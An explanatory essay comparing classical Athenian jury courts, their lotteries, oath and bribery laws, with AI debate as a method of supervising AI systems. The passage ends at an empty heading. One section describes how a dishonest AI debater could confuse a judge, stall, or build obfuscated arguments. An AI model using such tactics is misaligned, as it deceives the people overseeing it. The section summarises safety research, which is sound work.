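# Athenian Jury Courts Chosen by Lot as a Precedent for Lay Judges of AI Debate

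## Athenian jury courts and AI debate: the background

A dikasterion (plural dikasteria) was a popular court in classical Athens. Several hundred citizens, picked by lot, listened to two opposing speakers and chose between them by majority vote. AI debate is a proposed way of supervising artificial intelligence in which two AI systems argue against each other and a person or a weaker AI model picks the winner. In both, the listeners usually know less than the speakers but must decide whom to believe.

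### The courts and the men who sat in them

Athens had no public prosecutor, no legal profession and no police force that investigated crimes. *An Introduction to the Athenian Legal System*, by the historians Bers and Lanni, describes a system in which everyone in the courtroom, including the presiding magistrate, was basically a layman. English writers translate *dikastes*, the Greek word for a member of the panel, as "juror" or "judge", because these men decided questions of both law and fact.

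The courts took their classical form in the middle of the fifth century BC. In 462/1 the politician Ephialtes stripped the Areopagus, an old aristocratic council, of many of its powers and gave them to the citizens' Assembly, the Council of Five Hundred and the courts. The courts probably gained the supervision of officials (Mirhady 2006, *Aristotle and the Law Courts*). Pericles later introduced pay for jurors. Apart from two short spells of oligarchy, the system ran until Macedon ended the democracy in 322 BC. Cammack (2013) argues that the ancient sources give the courts a better claim than the Assembly to have been the democracy's central institution, though modern accounts tend to favour the Assembly.

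Each year about 6,000 men over thirty swore the jurors' oath, and a lottery on the day of the trial filled the panels from among them. Nobody is sure whether 6,000 was a fixed quota. Mirhady thinks it was more likely the rough number who usually took part, since other evidence points to only three conditions for service: being a citizen, being over thirty and owing no debt to the city. The courts sat on 150 to 200 days a year, and more men turned up than the panels could seat.

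Athenian jurors earned three obols, or half a drachma, for a day in court, too little for money to have been their only reason to come. The main source for the figure is *The Athenian Constitution*, a description of the city's government from the 320s BC attributed to Aristotle. The same passage gives the pay for an ordinary meeting of the Assembly as a full drachma and for a day on the Council as five obols. Bers and Lanni infer that most jurors were poor enough for a fraction of a labourer's wage to matter to them, and that many were well past thirty, since older men had more free time in an economy of heavy physical work. They admit that the evidence falls short of proof.

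Women, slaves and resident foreigners could not serve as jurors. Citizens could vote in the Assembly at eighteen but could not sit on a jury until thirty. So when a speaker called the jurors "the Athenians", he was addressing a sample of male citizens aged thirty or over, a small minority of a population in the hundreds of thousands.

The size of the panel depended on the type of case. Only the injured party, or the family if the victim was dead, could bring a private suit (*dike*). Any citizen could bring a public suit (*graphe*), usually over something that affected the whole community. This division differed from the modern one between civil and criminal law. Murder, for example, was a private matter, and it went to separate, older courts. Aristotle gives panels of 201 jurors for private suits over claims of up to 1,000 drachmas and 401 for anything larger. Public suits normally had about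 500, and the most important cases had 1,001, 1,501 or even 2,001. The odd numbers made a tie unlikely. A prosecutor in a public suit who won less than a fifth of the votes risked a fine of 1,000 drachmas, which Bers and Lanni estimate was perhaps 500 days' wages for a skilled workman.

Under the rule for private suits, bigger cases got larger juries because they deserved the attention of more citizens. Mirhady finds no sign in the rule of an early theory of collective intelligence, in which more jurors would give a more accurate verdict, and nobody seems to have claimed that 401 men would reach a juster result than 201.

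### The oath

Jurors swore their oath once a year, on a hill outside the city walls, and not afresh for each trial. No ancient source preserves the full wording. A version does stand in the manuscripts of one of Demosthenes' speeches, but scholars agree that a later editor put it there. Harris (2006), in *The Rule of Law in Athenian Democracy*, lists four promises that are reasonably secure:

1. to vote according to the laws and decrees of the Athenian people;
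2. to vote only on matters that belong to the charge;
3. to listen equally to accuser and defendant;
4. to vote with one's "most just judgment".

Scholars still argue about the fourth clause of the jurors' oath, the promise of just judgment. Harris takes it as a fallback for cases that no law covered. The ancient lexicographer Pollux gives the clause with that limit, and so do comparable oaths from other Greek cities. The roughly one hundred surviving court speeches contain dozens of references to the duty to follow the laws and only two to the fallback. However, two other speeches quote the promise without the limit.

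Sørensen (2018), in *Hippodamus of Miletus and the Character of the Athenian Dikastic Oath*, argues that the jurors' promise to do justice applied to every verdict. The evidence is a complaint by Hippodamus, a town planner who worked in and around Athens, that an all-or-nothing vote forced jurors to break their oath. Suppose a juror thought a man guilty but the proposed penalty too harsh. Either vote would be unjust, but it would be perjury only if the juror had sworn to do justice in every case. Hippodamus wanted to give jurors tablets on which they could write a verdict between the two.

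Harris draws on more texts than Sørensen, who relies on one chapter of Aristotle's *Politics*. Sørensen grants that the chapter's short summary of Hippodamus' proposal fits either reading, so Sørensen's argument rests on Aristotle's long criticism of the proposal later in the chapter. The dispute matters because it concerns whether jurors thought they were applying a rule or deciding what was right. It is hard to settle from practice because jurors voted in secret and gave no reasons, so no record could show which reading a given juror followed.

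### A trial from summons to verdict

The prosecutor delivered the summons in person, with witnesses. A magistrate then held a preliminary hearing, but he did not throw out weak cases or define the issues for trial. In the fourth century most private suits went next to a public arbitrator, a citizen in his sixtieth year. If either side rejected the arbitrator's decision, he sealed each side's evidence and pleadings, and the laws it had quoted, in a separate urn. Aristotle adds that neither side could use anything else in court.

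At trial, each party had a fixed amount of speaking time, measured by a water-clock. Some private cases took less than an hour, and no trial lasted longer than a day. Litigants had to speak for themselves, though they could give some of their time to a supporting speaker (*synegoros*), often a friend or relative. They could also memorize a speech bought from a professional speechwriter (*logographer*), and those who did so kept quiet about it.

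Athenian courts had no professional judge to give directions. The presiding magistrate, also chosen by lot, did not explain the law to the jurors or stop speakers who wandered off the subject. Each litigant found and quoted whatever laws helped his side, and some surviving speeches cite none. If a speaker misrepresented a law, the only immediate check was heckling from jurors or bystanders who knew better. The parties could question each other, but from the early fourth century witnesses only swore to a written statement and were no longer cross-examined.

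The jurors voted as soon as the speeches were over. Officials gave each man two bronze ballots, small discs with an axle through the middle. A hollow axle counted for the prosecutor and a solid one for the defendant. A juror could hide which was which by pinching the ends of the axles as he dropped one ballot into the urn for votes and the other into the urn for discards. The jurors held no formal discussion before voting. Aristotle noted with approval that most lawgivers forbade jurors to confer, though Mirhady cannot see how anyone could have enforced such a ban. Bers and Lanni suggest that the shouting during the speeches may have served as a crude substitute for discussion, since it let jurors share what they knew of the laws and the witnesses.

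The majority decided, and there was no appeal. Bers and Lanni explain that a loser could attack the result only indirectly, by suing a witness for false testimony or by starting a new case on a different pretext.

### Matters of judgment

Much of the jurors' work had little to do with establishing facts. Where the law did not fix a penalty, each side proposed one, and the jurors voted a second time and had to choose one of the two. At the trial of Socrates in 399 BC, they chose death over a fine. No later discovery could have shown that choice to be correct, whereas a found document can show who owed money to whom.

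Juries also had the final say on whether a newly selected official was fit to serve, and they tried officials accused of misconduct in office. They could strike down a decree of the Assembly as unlawful, and in the fourth century they could also reject a law as bad for the city. Speakers in cases about decrees freely mixed arguments about legality with arguments about the good of the city. When Ctesiphon stood trial for proposing a public crown for Demosthenes, one dispute was over a word in the law about crowns that could mean either "term of office" or "magistrate". Harris points out that neither speaker called the word ambiguous; each treated his own reading as the natural one and left the jurors to choose. The case also raised a much larger question, whether Demosthenes' career had been good for Athens.

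Athenian juries also decided questions of taste. The Council used to judge plans for public buildings and the robe made for the goddess Athena, but Aristotle reports that the Athenians moved these decisions to a jury chosen by lot because they thought the Council had shown favouritism. They gave the decisions to people with no special knowledge of architecture or weaving, apparently because such people owed nobody a favour. This is a reason to trust a jury's impartiality, but it doesn't show whether the jury chose good buildings.

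### AI debate

Developers can train an AI system by having people rate its answers, but this works only if the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for questions too hard to rate directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, see a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides who said the most true and useful things. One debater's win is the other's loss. Developers use the verdicts to train the system, and after enough debates they can ask it for its answer without holding a debate. In Athens, by contrast, the purpose of a trial was the verdict itself, and a defendant could lose his property or life through a single one.

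"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge can follow a single line of argument down to a claim small enough to assess, without seeing a full list of every destination's pros and cons.

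A mathematical example shows how much debate could achieve. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a number so large that nobody could count them all. Bob asks her for the count in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, so the judge only has to do some addition and test whether that number is prime.

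In complexity theory terms, let *H* be a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation on a question *q*. A judge who checks a single proposed answer *x* can settle questions of the form "there is an *x* such that *H(q, x)* holds", which make up the class NP. In a debate, the moves alternate, so the question becomes whether there is an *x₀* such that for every reply *x₁* there is an *x₂*, and so on, such that *H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)* holds. With perfect play and enough rounds, debate reaches the class PSPACE, which is thought to be far larger than NP and includes perfect play in many board games. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and real debaters do not play perfectly.

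"AI Safety via Debate" rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, honesty is the winning strategy and training should produce honest debaters. The paper treats the premise as something to test in each setting, and its own test used images of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six randomly chosen pixels named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the six pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the test was rather tame because neither debater could fake a pixel, whereas an Athenian litigant could misstate a law or bring a lying witness.

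The premise can fail in known ways. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a simple formal model in which debaters could have reason to confuse the judge or to stall to delay losing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a case so tangled that the opponent can only guess where the error is and cannot show it to the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an experimental study, dropped the original scheme's requirement that a debater caught in a lie should lose automatically. It also let judges report a probability instead of a flat verdict, so that a confused judge could say so. Hippodamus had wanted to free Athenian jurors from a similar all-or-nothing choice.

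Researchers usually test whether the opposition helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and nobody argues back. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, made this comparison with AI models as judges, on programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weighs right and wrong answers equally. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked less after hearing the critic, taking the criticism as testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that, besides hearing two sides, the judge has to be able and willing to check what they say.

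Irving and colleagues called legal argument a useful analogy for AI debate, since experts in court explain their case to juries who lack expert knowledge. They thought that knowing when such arguments lead to the truth would help in designing AI debates. They also worried that judges might stick to what they already believed. The first remedy they listed, a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, closely resembles a dikasterion. One difference is that AI debaters may choose which answer to defend, and may even choose the same one, whereas an Athenian defendant who wanted to win had to argue that he was innocent.

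Elasky and colleagues could score their judges because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Athenians had no comparable way to check a jury's verdict, and people who use AI debate on questions of policy or ethics will not have one either. Irving and colleagues concede that one can easily believe that debate works for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where the judge may start from a mistaken moral feeling that no argument will change.

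## How jurors were drawn by lot: Aristotle's account and the surviving machines

The last seven chapters of *The Athenian Constitution* describe a juror's day in court in the 320s BC, from arrival to payment. Aristotle gives a reason for many of the steps, nearly always that it prevents cheating.

### From the entrance to the courtroom

Athens divided its citizens into ten tribes. Demont (2010) explains in *Allotment and Democracy in Ancient Greece* that each tribe combined demes (the villages and districts where citizens registered) from the city, the coast and the interior. Each tribe had its own entrance to the courts, with ten chests in front of it.

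A man who wanted to serve brought his ticket (*pinakion*), a small boxwood plate with his name, his father's name, his deme and a letter from alpha to kappa. The letter showed which of his tribe's ten sections he belonged to. He dropped the ticket into the chest with the same letter, and an attendant shook the chests. An official then drew one ticket from each chest. Each of the nine archons, the city's chief magistrates, did this for one tribe, and a clerk did it for the tenth.

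The owner of that ticket became the ticket-hanger for his section. He took the tickets out of the chest and hung them in one column of an allotment machine (*kleroterion*), a stone slab with columns of slots on its face and a tube down one side. He automatically got a place on a jury. Aristotle explains that the Athenians chose the ticket-hanger by lot because a man who always did the job might tamper with the results.

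Each tribe had two machines with five columns each, so every section had its own column. Each row held five tickets from five different sections. The archon put black and white bronze dice into the machine, with one white die for every five jurors the tribe had to supply. On the usual reconstruction, the dice came out of a tube one at a time and decided the rows in order from the top down. All five men in a row served if its die was white and went home if it was black. The tickets were already hanging when the dice came out, so a crooked ticket-hanger could not know which rows would be chosen unless he had an accomplice at the tube.

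A crier called out the winners, and each of them drew a counter from a vase. Each counter carried a letter from lambda onwards, a range the sections did not use, and each letter stood for one of that day's courts. A separate lottery had already decided which letter was posted over each court. The juror showed his counter to the archon, who dropped the juror's ticket into a chest bound for that court. Aristotle says this was meant to make each juror go where the lot sent him and to stop anyone from gathering jurors of his own choosing in one court.

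At the end of the day, officials in each court also used the tickets to call the jurors up by name and pay them. A juror who had slipped into the wrong court would presumably not have been paid.

An attendant then gave the juror a staff in the colour painted on the lintel over his court's door. Anyone who entered another court would be carrying a staff of the wrong colour. At the door, an official chosen by lot gave the juror a token, whose use Aristotle does not explain. Volunteers who were not chosen took back their tickets and left.

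The presiding magistrates were assigned to courts by lot so that none would know his court in advance. Once the courts were full, two officials put dice in the colours of the courts into one box and dice with the magistrates' names into another. A die drawn from each box matched a magistrate to a court.

Each presiding magistrate then drew ten of his jurors' tickets, one from each tribe, and five from those ten. One of the five men watched the water-clock and the other four counted the votes. Aristotle says this stopped anyone from tampering with the timekeeper or the vote-counters beforehand. The remaining five organized the pay, with a separate spot in the court for each tribe, so that several hundred men would not crowd together.

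### An example with 2,500 volunteers

Suppose 250 men from each of the ten tribes turn up on a day when the city needs three courts of 500. There are 2,500 volunteers for 1,500 places, so each tribe has to supply 150 men.

If the volunteers are spread evenly over the ten sections, each column holds 25 tickets. The tribe's two machines then have 25 full rows each, or 50 in total. A white die selects the five men in a row, so the archon needs 30 white dice to fill 150 places and 20 black dice for the remaining rows. Each volunteer has a 60% chance of serving.

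The vase holds 150 counters. Aristotle does not say how many carried each letter, but an even split would give 50 for each court. Every court would then have 50 men from every tribe, and a volunteer would have a one in five chance of serving in any particular court.

These figures don't account for the ticket-hangers, who automatically get ten places per tribe. The other 240 men compete for the remaining 140 places. Their tickets fill 48 rows, so the archon uses 28 white dice and 20 black, and each man's chance of selection drops to about 58%.

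If each machine gets 15 white dice, the columns guarantee exactly 15 jurors from every section, which drawing 150 names from a hat would not. Statisticians would call this a stratified sample. The drawback is that the five men in a row are either all chosen or all rejected.

Turnout cannot have been so even across the sections. If 30 men came from one section and 18 from the next, some rows near the bottom of the machine would have had gaps. Aristotle says only that the sections were about equal in size and does not explain what happened to the leftover tickets.

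### The speeches and the vote

On a day for private suits, the litigants swore to keep to the point at issue. Aristotle does not mention this oath for public suits, and he gives no penalty for breaking it. Since the presiding magistrate let speakers digress, only the jurors could enforce the oath.

A court heard several private suits in a day but only one public suit. In private suits the water-clock allowance depended on how much money was at stake. The standard English translation gives the allowance in "gallons", but each one is a Greek measure of a little over three litres.

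| Private suit | First speech, each side | Second speech, each side |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 drachmas | 10 measures | 3 measures |
| 1,000 to 5,000 drachmas | 7 measures | 2 measures |
| Less than 1,000 drachmas | 5 measures | 2 measures |
| Rival claimants | 6 measures | no second speech |

Speaking time rose more slowly than the sum in dispute. A 10,000-drachma dispute got 26 measures of water in total, and a 500-drachma dispute got 14.

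The juror in charge of the water clock stopped it while the clerk read out a law, a decree, a treaty or a sworn statement. A litigant in an ordinary private suit could therefore quote as many documents as he liked without losing speaking time. In cases that could end in death, exile, prison, loss of civil rights or confiscation of property, the court worked to a measured day, each side had an equal share of the water, and the clock kept running while documents were read. The measured day was based on the length of a day in Poseideon, a midwinter month, so the allotted time would have fitted into the shortest days of the year.

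Before the vote, the crier gave both parties a last chance to protest against any of the evidence. Officials handed out the ballots in full view of the litigants, who could see that no juror received two hollow or two solid ones. The two urns stood apart so that no one could slip in extra ballots, and the bronze urn, which took the votes that counted, had a lid that let through only one ballot at a time.

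Jurors hid which ballot they were casting, so a litigant could not punish those who voted against him or check that a bribed juror had voted as agreed.

When jurors voted, they gave up their staves and received a bronze voucher marked with a three, which they exchanged for their pay of three obols. Aristotle says this made sure everyone voted, because only voters got a voucher. However, the Greek text is damaged here, and Boegehold (1960) warns in *Aristotle's Athenaion Politeia 65,2* that editors have partly reconstructed the passage, so the voucher rule is less secure than most of the procedure.

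Attendants emptied the bronze urn onto a board with a hole for each ballot, which made the hollow and solid ones easy to see and count. The crier announced both totals, and a tie went to the defendant. If there was a second vote on damages, the jurors first handed back their vouchers, took up their staves again and heard each side for half a measure of water.

The lotteries and the ballot protected the jury from people who wanted to pick, bribe or intimidate jurors. They did not test whether a juror had understood the case or help him check what a speaker told him, so they left him exposed to clever and misleading speeches, which are the main worry in AI debate.

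### How far the finds bear Aristotle out

When *The Athenian Constitution* was rediscovered in the nineteenth century, scholars took *kleroterion* to mean a room, so the standard translation gives each tribe two rooms for drawing lots, with five "bars" in each. Archaeologists already knew of some marble blocks with rows of slots on one side and decrees honouring officials on the other, but did not know what the slots were for.

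The American archaeologist Sterling Dow solved both puzzles in 1937. As Demont recounts, one of the decrees orders the secretary to inscribe it on "a kleroterion of stone", and Dow realized that the word must mean the block itself. The slots were the right shape for tickets, and the passage in Aristotle now made sense. Because the object, its name and the description all fit together, the identification is about as secure as ancient history allows.

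Most of the surviving machines are too late, though. Papazarkadas points out in *Courts, Magistrates and Allotment Procedures* that they date from the Hellenistic period, after the classical democracy had ended, and that historians have hardly noticed the problem. Only one machine is firmly dated, to 162/1 BC. Four others name Habron as treasurer of the court fees. Stephen Tracy dated these four to around 180 BC from the shapes of the letters, but Papazarkadas prefers the 160s because the city seems to have been replacing its machines then.

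Papazarkadas' case rests partly on two old machines that the Athenians took out of use in 164/3 BC and carved with decrees on the back. One of them had 300 slots in six columns, which suits a city of twelve tribes better than the ten tribes Aristotle describes. Athens had no twelve-tribe system before 307/6 BC, so even this older machine was probably made after Aristotle's death. It may also never have been used in a court. Agora Excavations' *Fragment of an allotment machine (kleroterion)*, a catalogue entry, describes a machine from the twelve-tribe period that was probably used to pick committees in the Council House.

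Papazarkadas links the new machines to a rise in lawsuits as business grew after Athens regained the trading island of Delos in 167 BC. If this is right, the stones are good evidence that Athenians still drew jurors by lot 160 years after Aristotle wrote, but weaker evidence for the details of his account. *Kleroterion*, a report on a digital reconstruction from 2022, notes that the fragments differ in their numbers of slots and columns, and that no find proves that jurors were selected with two machines per tribe, a detail that depends on Aristotle's text alone.

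Many bronze tickets survive from the fourth century, and they are older than the boxwood ones Aristotle describes. Kroll (2021), in *Two Dikastic Pinakia*, discusses a large group from the 360s. An owl stamp, copied from the three-obol coin, certified that the owner was one of the year's 6,000 sworn jurors. The engravers punched or drilled holes at the ends of the letters so that nobody could replace one man's name with another's.

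At least one person got around the holes. A ticket that first belonged to a man called Meidon later carried the name of Pistokles, from the same deme, and the second engraver had worked as many of the old holes as possible into the new letters. Kroll thinks people usually sold their tickets, but suspects this one was a favour to an elderly acquaintance who needed the jury pay, since Meidon came from a prominent family and Pistokles was an obscure man who died soon afterwards.

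The ballots match Aristotle's account best. Excavators found the foundations of a fourth-century building under the Stoa of Attalos, a later colonnade on the east side of the Agora (the main square). A container made from two clay channels stood on the building's floor, with five wheel-shaped bronze ballots inside and a sixth close by. The excavator thought so many ballots could hardly have ended up together anywhere but in a court, and Boegehold agrees. The container looks nothing like the bronze and wooden urns Aristotle describes, so the equipment must have varied, but jurors in the fourth century clearly voted with ballots of this kind.

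Eight bronze tokens marked with letters were also found in the area, one of them in the container. Boegehold argues that jurors received tokens like these at the door. An eta on a round token looks like a zeta when turned sideways, so the engravers added an extra stroke to the eta. Some tokens have a lion's head on the other side and some the head of Athena, perhaps so that a man who brought his own token from home would be caught with the wrong design. Papazarkadas reports that similar lead tokens from the third century showed jurors where to sit and served as pay vouchers.

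### How the dice came out

Nobody has found the tube of an allotment machine. The stones have a funnel at the top and a groove down the side, but according to the French research institute IRAA, nothing is left of the mechanism that released the dice. Dow proposed one method, and Bishop (1970) proposed another in *The Cleroterium*.

Scholars have also built machines to test how the lottery could have worked. In CNRS News' *The Machine that Selected the Citizens of Athens*, a 2018 film, the archaeologists Liliane Lopez-Rabatel and Nicolas Bresch try out a stone replica with two removable pins across the tube. Pulling one pin lets a single die fall while the other holds back the rest. The archaeologists hang 85 tickets in 17 rows and use three white dice and 14 black ones to pick 15 people.

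IRAA then planned a larger trial in the Agora for 4 October 2024, with 150 participants and 25 places, partly because nobody knows how long a draw took or how much space it needed. École française d'Athènes (2025) confirms that the experiment went ahead with a complete machine. Such trials can rule out a method that jams or takes all morning, but success in a trial does not prove that the Athenians used that method.

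The dice may not have been cubes. Aristotle's word means cubes, but Boegehold says that the second-century machines used small balls, and the digital reconstruction also favours balls. The shape matters because the dice could not change order once they were in the narrow tube, so the lottery depended on how well somebody had mixed them before or while pouring them in. Without a tube or a set of dice, no one can measure how fair the draw was. Bresch stresses that the volunteers could watch the draw, and that may have been the main safeguard.

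### Panels of 500 or 501

Aristotle says that most courts had 500 members and that two or three of them joined for the most important cases, but he gives odd numbers for the panels that heard private suits. Hellenistic inscriptions also record courts of 501, which according to Papazarkadas reviewed grants of citizenship. So the 500 may be a round figure for 501.

The machine is hard to reconcile with a jury of 501. Each white die picked five men, and the ticket-hangers came in tens, so no combination of dice could produce that number. Somebody would have had to add the odd man another way, and Aristotle mentions none. Boegehold's lettered tokens also point to a round number. One set had 25 different signs, the 24 letters of the alphabet plus one more, and 500 divides evenly by 25. But Boegehold deliberately left the question of the odd man open.

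The rule about ties would make most sense if panels had an even number of jurors. It does not prove that they did, since a panel of 501 could also tie if one man fell ill or failed to vote.

### Why there were so many lotteries

Boegehold counts eight separate kinds of allotment in Aristotle's court day and sees little wasted effort in them. Carawan (2015), in *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria*, disagrees because the layers of chance look redundant. If the dice had already picked jurors at random and the counters had scattered them among the courts, the ten lettered sections had no obvious purpose. Dow was also puzzled, because if the Athenians drew five men at once to save time, they could have used ten columns and halved the number of dice.

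Religion is one possible explanation. Demont shows that Greeks often used the lot to let the gods decide. In 352/1 BC, to settle a question about some sacred land, the Athenians wrote two opposite proposals on strips of tin, sealed one in a gold vase and the other in a silver vase, and asked the oracle at Delphi which vase to follow. But Aristotle never mentions the gods in connection with the jury lottery.

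Carawan (2016), in *Court reform, klērōtēria, and comic testimony*, suggests that the sections began as a way of balancing regions. He thinks each man's letter depended on where he was registered, while most scholars have assumed it was assigned at random. Each of the tribe's three regions (city, coast and interior) probably had three letters, so any row of five tickets would have included at least one from each region.

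This would explain why the Athenians built a machine that took equal numbers from every section, which would have been pointless if the letters were random. The direct evidence is weaker. Carawan cites a speech of 348 BC in which Mantitheos complains that he and his half-brother, who shared his name and deme, would have identical tickets. If the letters had been random, theirs would probably have differed. But Mantitheos was in court to show how confusing the shared name was, so he had good reason not to mention a letter that told them apart.

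Carawan also uses comedy as evidence of how the system developed. The chorus in Aristophanes' *Wasps*, from the 420s BC, are old comrades from the same part of the country who go to court together. Carawan infers that jurors at that time belonged to one court for a long period, so anyone with a case there could find out who they were.

On this account, by the late 390s the machines stood in local centres and picked jurors for the whole year. Each juror got a section letter, and on court days a simple lottery in the Agora matched letters to courts, so that a whole section served together. The evidence is two jokes in Aristophanes. In *Congresswomen* the heroine says she will set up the allotment machines in the Agora and use them to assign people to dinner, from which Carawan infers that they were not normally there. In *Wealth* a slave tells an old man that his letter has come up for the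 court of the coffin and that Charon, the ferryman of the dead, is already handing out the tokens.

Another line in *Wealth* is about jurors who try to enroll under several letters. A man with more than one letter had more chances to serve, or to get onto a case where someone was paying bribes. Carawan thinks this abuse led the Athenians to move the machines into the Agora and draw individual jurors there on the day.

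The change had come by about 370 BC, when the comic poet Euboulos listed allotment machines among the things for sale in the Agora. He also wrote a riddle about an upright figure, bored through from head to foot, that gives birth to men one at a time. Bronze tickets had appeared in about 378, and those with drilled letters followed in the 360s.

Jokes are poor evidence for dates and procedures, and Carawan's middle stage, with its local machines and yearly draw, is mostly inference. The broad change from known groups in known courts to a fresh draw each morning is better supported, since Aristotle describes the final system. This change also suggests a less tidy reason for having so many lotteries, which is that the Athenians may have added each new one to stop a particular trick without removing the old ones.

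## Bribery of jurors: laws, scandals and the odds against a briber

The best-known story of jury bribery at Athens concerns Anytus, a general tried in about 409 BC for failing to save Pylos. Athens had held Pylos, a fort in Spartan territory, since 425.

### Anytus and the loss of Pylos

Aristotle writes that bribery of jurors began after Pericles started paying them, and that Anytus was the first to practise it, escaping conviction over Pylos by bribing the jury. Diodorus of Sicily, a historian of the first century BC, gives more background. Athens sent Anytus with thirty ships to relieve the fort at Pylos, but storms stopped him at Cape Malea and he turned back. The angry Athenians tried him for treason, and he used money to escape conviction. Diodorus too reports that people thought Anytus was the first Athenian to bribe a jury.

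Both accounts were written long after the trial, Aristotle's some eighty years later and Diodorus' about 350. They may not be independent. According to Livius' *Diodorus on Sphacteria*, a web page on the earlier fighting at Pylos, Diodorus almost certainly took his account of that campaign from Ephorus, a historian of the fourth century BC. If the story of the trial also came from Ephorus, both versions go back to what people were saying two generations after the event.

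Neither writer seems to have had a grudge against Anytus. Aristotle elsewhere lists him among the moderates of 404 BC, whose leader, Theramenes, Aristotle admired. But the bribery story comes straight after a complaint by Pericles' critics that pay had filled the juries with common people, and it suits that complaint, although Athens had been paying jurors for decades before anybody named a briber.

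Socrates' admirers did have a grudge against Anytus, who helped to prosecute Socrates in 399 BC, so they had reason to spread discreditable stories about him. Yet when Plato's *Meno* introduces Anytus, Socrates mentions a Theban who had recently taken a bribe but doesn't accuse Anytus of bribery. He remarks that the Athenians keep electing Anytus to their highest offices. *Bribing of Ismenias*, a commentary on the passage, interprets Socrates' compliments as covert snobbery about the family's new money. Perhaps the voters had not heard the bribery story, did not believe it, or did not care.

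Neither Aristotle nor Diodorus explains how many jurors Anytus paid, what he paid them or how anyone found out. A rich man's surprising acquittal could have been enough to start the rumour. If the story is true, the bribery happened under the older system, when people knew in advance which jurors would sit in which court, and the scandal may be one reason the Athenians gave that system up.

### The cases of the 340s and the bribery laws

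The next accusations come from a much better-placed witness, though not a disinterested one. In 346/5 BC the politician Aeschines prosecuted a rival, Timarchus, for speaking in the Assembly after having prostituted himself. Aeschines had no eyewitnesses, so he reminded the jurors of recent bribery cases. A man called Demophilos had accused people of trying to bribe the Assembly and the courts, and Nikostratos had just done the same. Juries had heard some of the cases, and others were still pending.

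Aeschines argued that nobody could have expected a witness in those trials to admit giving or taking a bribe, because the penalty for either was death. The jurors condemned the men anyway. He added that the condemned men were pitiable people who had given in to old age and poverty, which suggests that they had taken bribes rather than paid them.

Aeschines could hardly have invented trials that his audience would have remembered. His account of the evidence is less reliable, because he wanted a precedent for convicting a man without witnesses. A juror who had turned down a bribe could have testified safely, and so could a bystander. If the juries did convict on common knowledge alone, the death sentences are weak evidence that the men were guilty.

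These cases came a generation after Athens began drawing individual jurors on the day of the trial, so the daily draw had not ended attempts at bribery, or at least accusations of it. Some of the more elaborate precautions in Aristotle's account seem to date from around 340 BC and may have been a response to the investigations.

Athenians had a special verb, *dekazein*, for bribing a jury or an assembly. It looks like the Greek word for "ten", and one explanation is that bribers dealt with jurors in groups of ten. A law on the subject stands in *Against Stephanus II*, a speech under Demosthenes' name in which Apollodorus, a banker's son, accuses a witness of lying about a will. The law allowed a public suit against anyone who:

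- joined a conspiracy, or joined in bribing a court or the Council, whether he gave the money or received it;
- organized a clique to overthrow the democracy;
- took money as a supporting speaker in any suit.

The wording treats jury bribery as a crime that people commit together, which makes sense if a briber needed helpers to reach so many jurors. Apollodorus cited the law for its mention of conspiracy and was not alleging that anybody had bribed a jury.

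That law, as Apollodorus' clerk read it out, sets out a procedure but no penalty. *Against Meidias*, Demosthenes' speech against a wealthy enemy, contains a broader bribery law. Anyone who gave or took a bribe, or corrupted someone with promises, to the harm of the people or of any single citizen, lost his civil rights, as did his children, and the city confiscated his property. The wording of this law is uncertain because the documents in the manuscripts of Demosthenes' public speeches may be later insertions. *The documents in the public speeches of Demosthenes*, a thesis by Canevaro (2011), examines their authenticity.

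One source gives the penalty as death, another gives it as loss of rights and property, and the law specifically about juries specifies no penalty. Bribing a court may have carried a heavier penalty than bribery in general. Aeschines may also have picked the harshest outcome he knew of, because he went on to tell the jurors that Timarchus had done something worse.

### Why a large jury was thought harder to corrupt

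The oldest surviving argument that size protects a jury comes from an opponent of democracy whom modern scholars call the Old Oligarch. His pamphlet, the *Constitution of the Athenians*, was wrongly attributed to Xenophon. He writes that Athens' courts sit all year and still cannot deal with every wrongdoer, so someone might propose that fewer men judge each case. He answers that litigants could more easily influence and bribe a small jury, and that the verdicts would be much less just. Bonner (1926) interprets the proposal as a call for more panels, which would have had to be smaller.

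The Old Oligarch agrees with people who say that a bribe gets business through the Council or the Assembly, and adds that more would get done if more people paid. This makes his defence of large juries more persuasive than the same defence from a supporter of the system.

*The Old Oligarch* (2012) gives the pamphlet's usual date as after 446 BC and probably before 424, while Bonner puts it in 424. Osborne, in an edition also called *The Old Oligarch*, warns that there is no direct evidence for the author or the date. If the usual date is right, the Old Oligarch was discussing jury bribery at least fifteen years before Anytus is said to have introduced it. "First" may then mean only that Anytus was the first to become notorious for it.

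Aristotle makes a similar argument about the Council of Five Hundred, which lost its judicial powers to the people and their courts. He approves of the change because money and favours corrupt small bodies more easily than large ones. He gives a related example from elections by lot. Some officials used to come from individual demes, the demes sold the posts, and the Athenians then drew those officials from the whole tribe instead. (They left the demes their share of Council members and dockyard guards.)

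The Council had 500 members, the same as an ordinary court, so if the courts really were harder to corrupt, the number of jurors cannot have been the reason. The Council's members served for a year and everybody could learn who they were, whereas the courts drew a new jury of 500 each morning from a much larger body of volunteers. Aristotle may have been comparing the Council with the whole people rather than with any one jury, but the arithmetic of bribery also suggests that the size of the pool was what mattered.

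### What a briber would have needed

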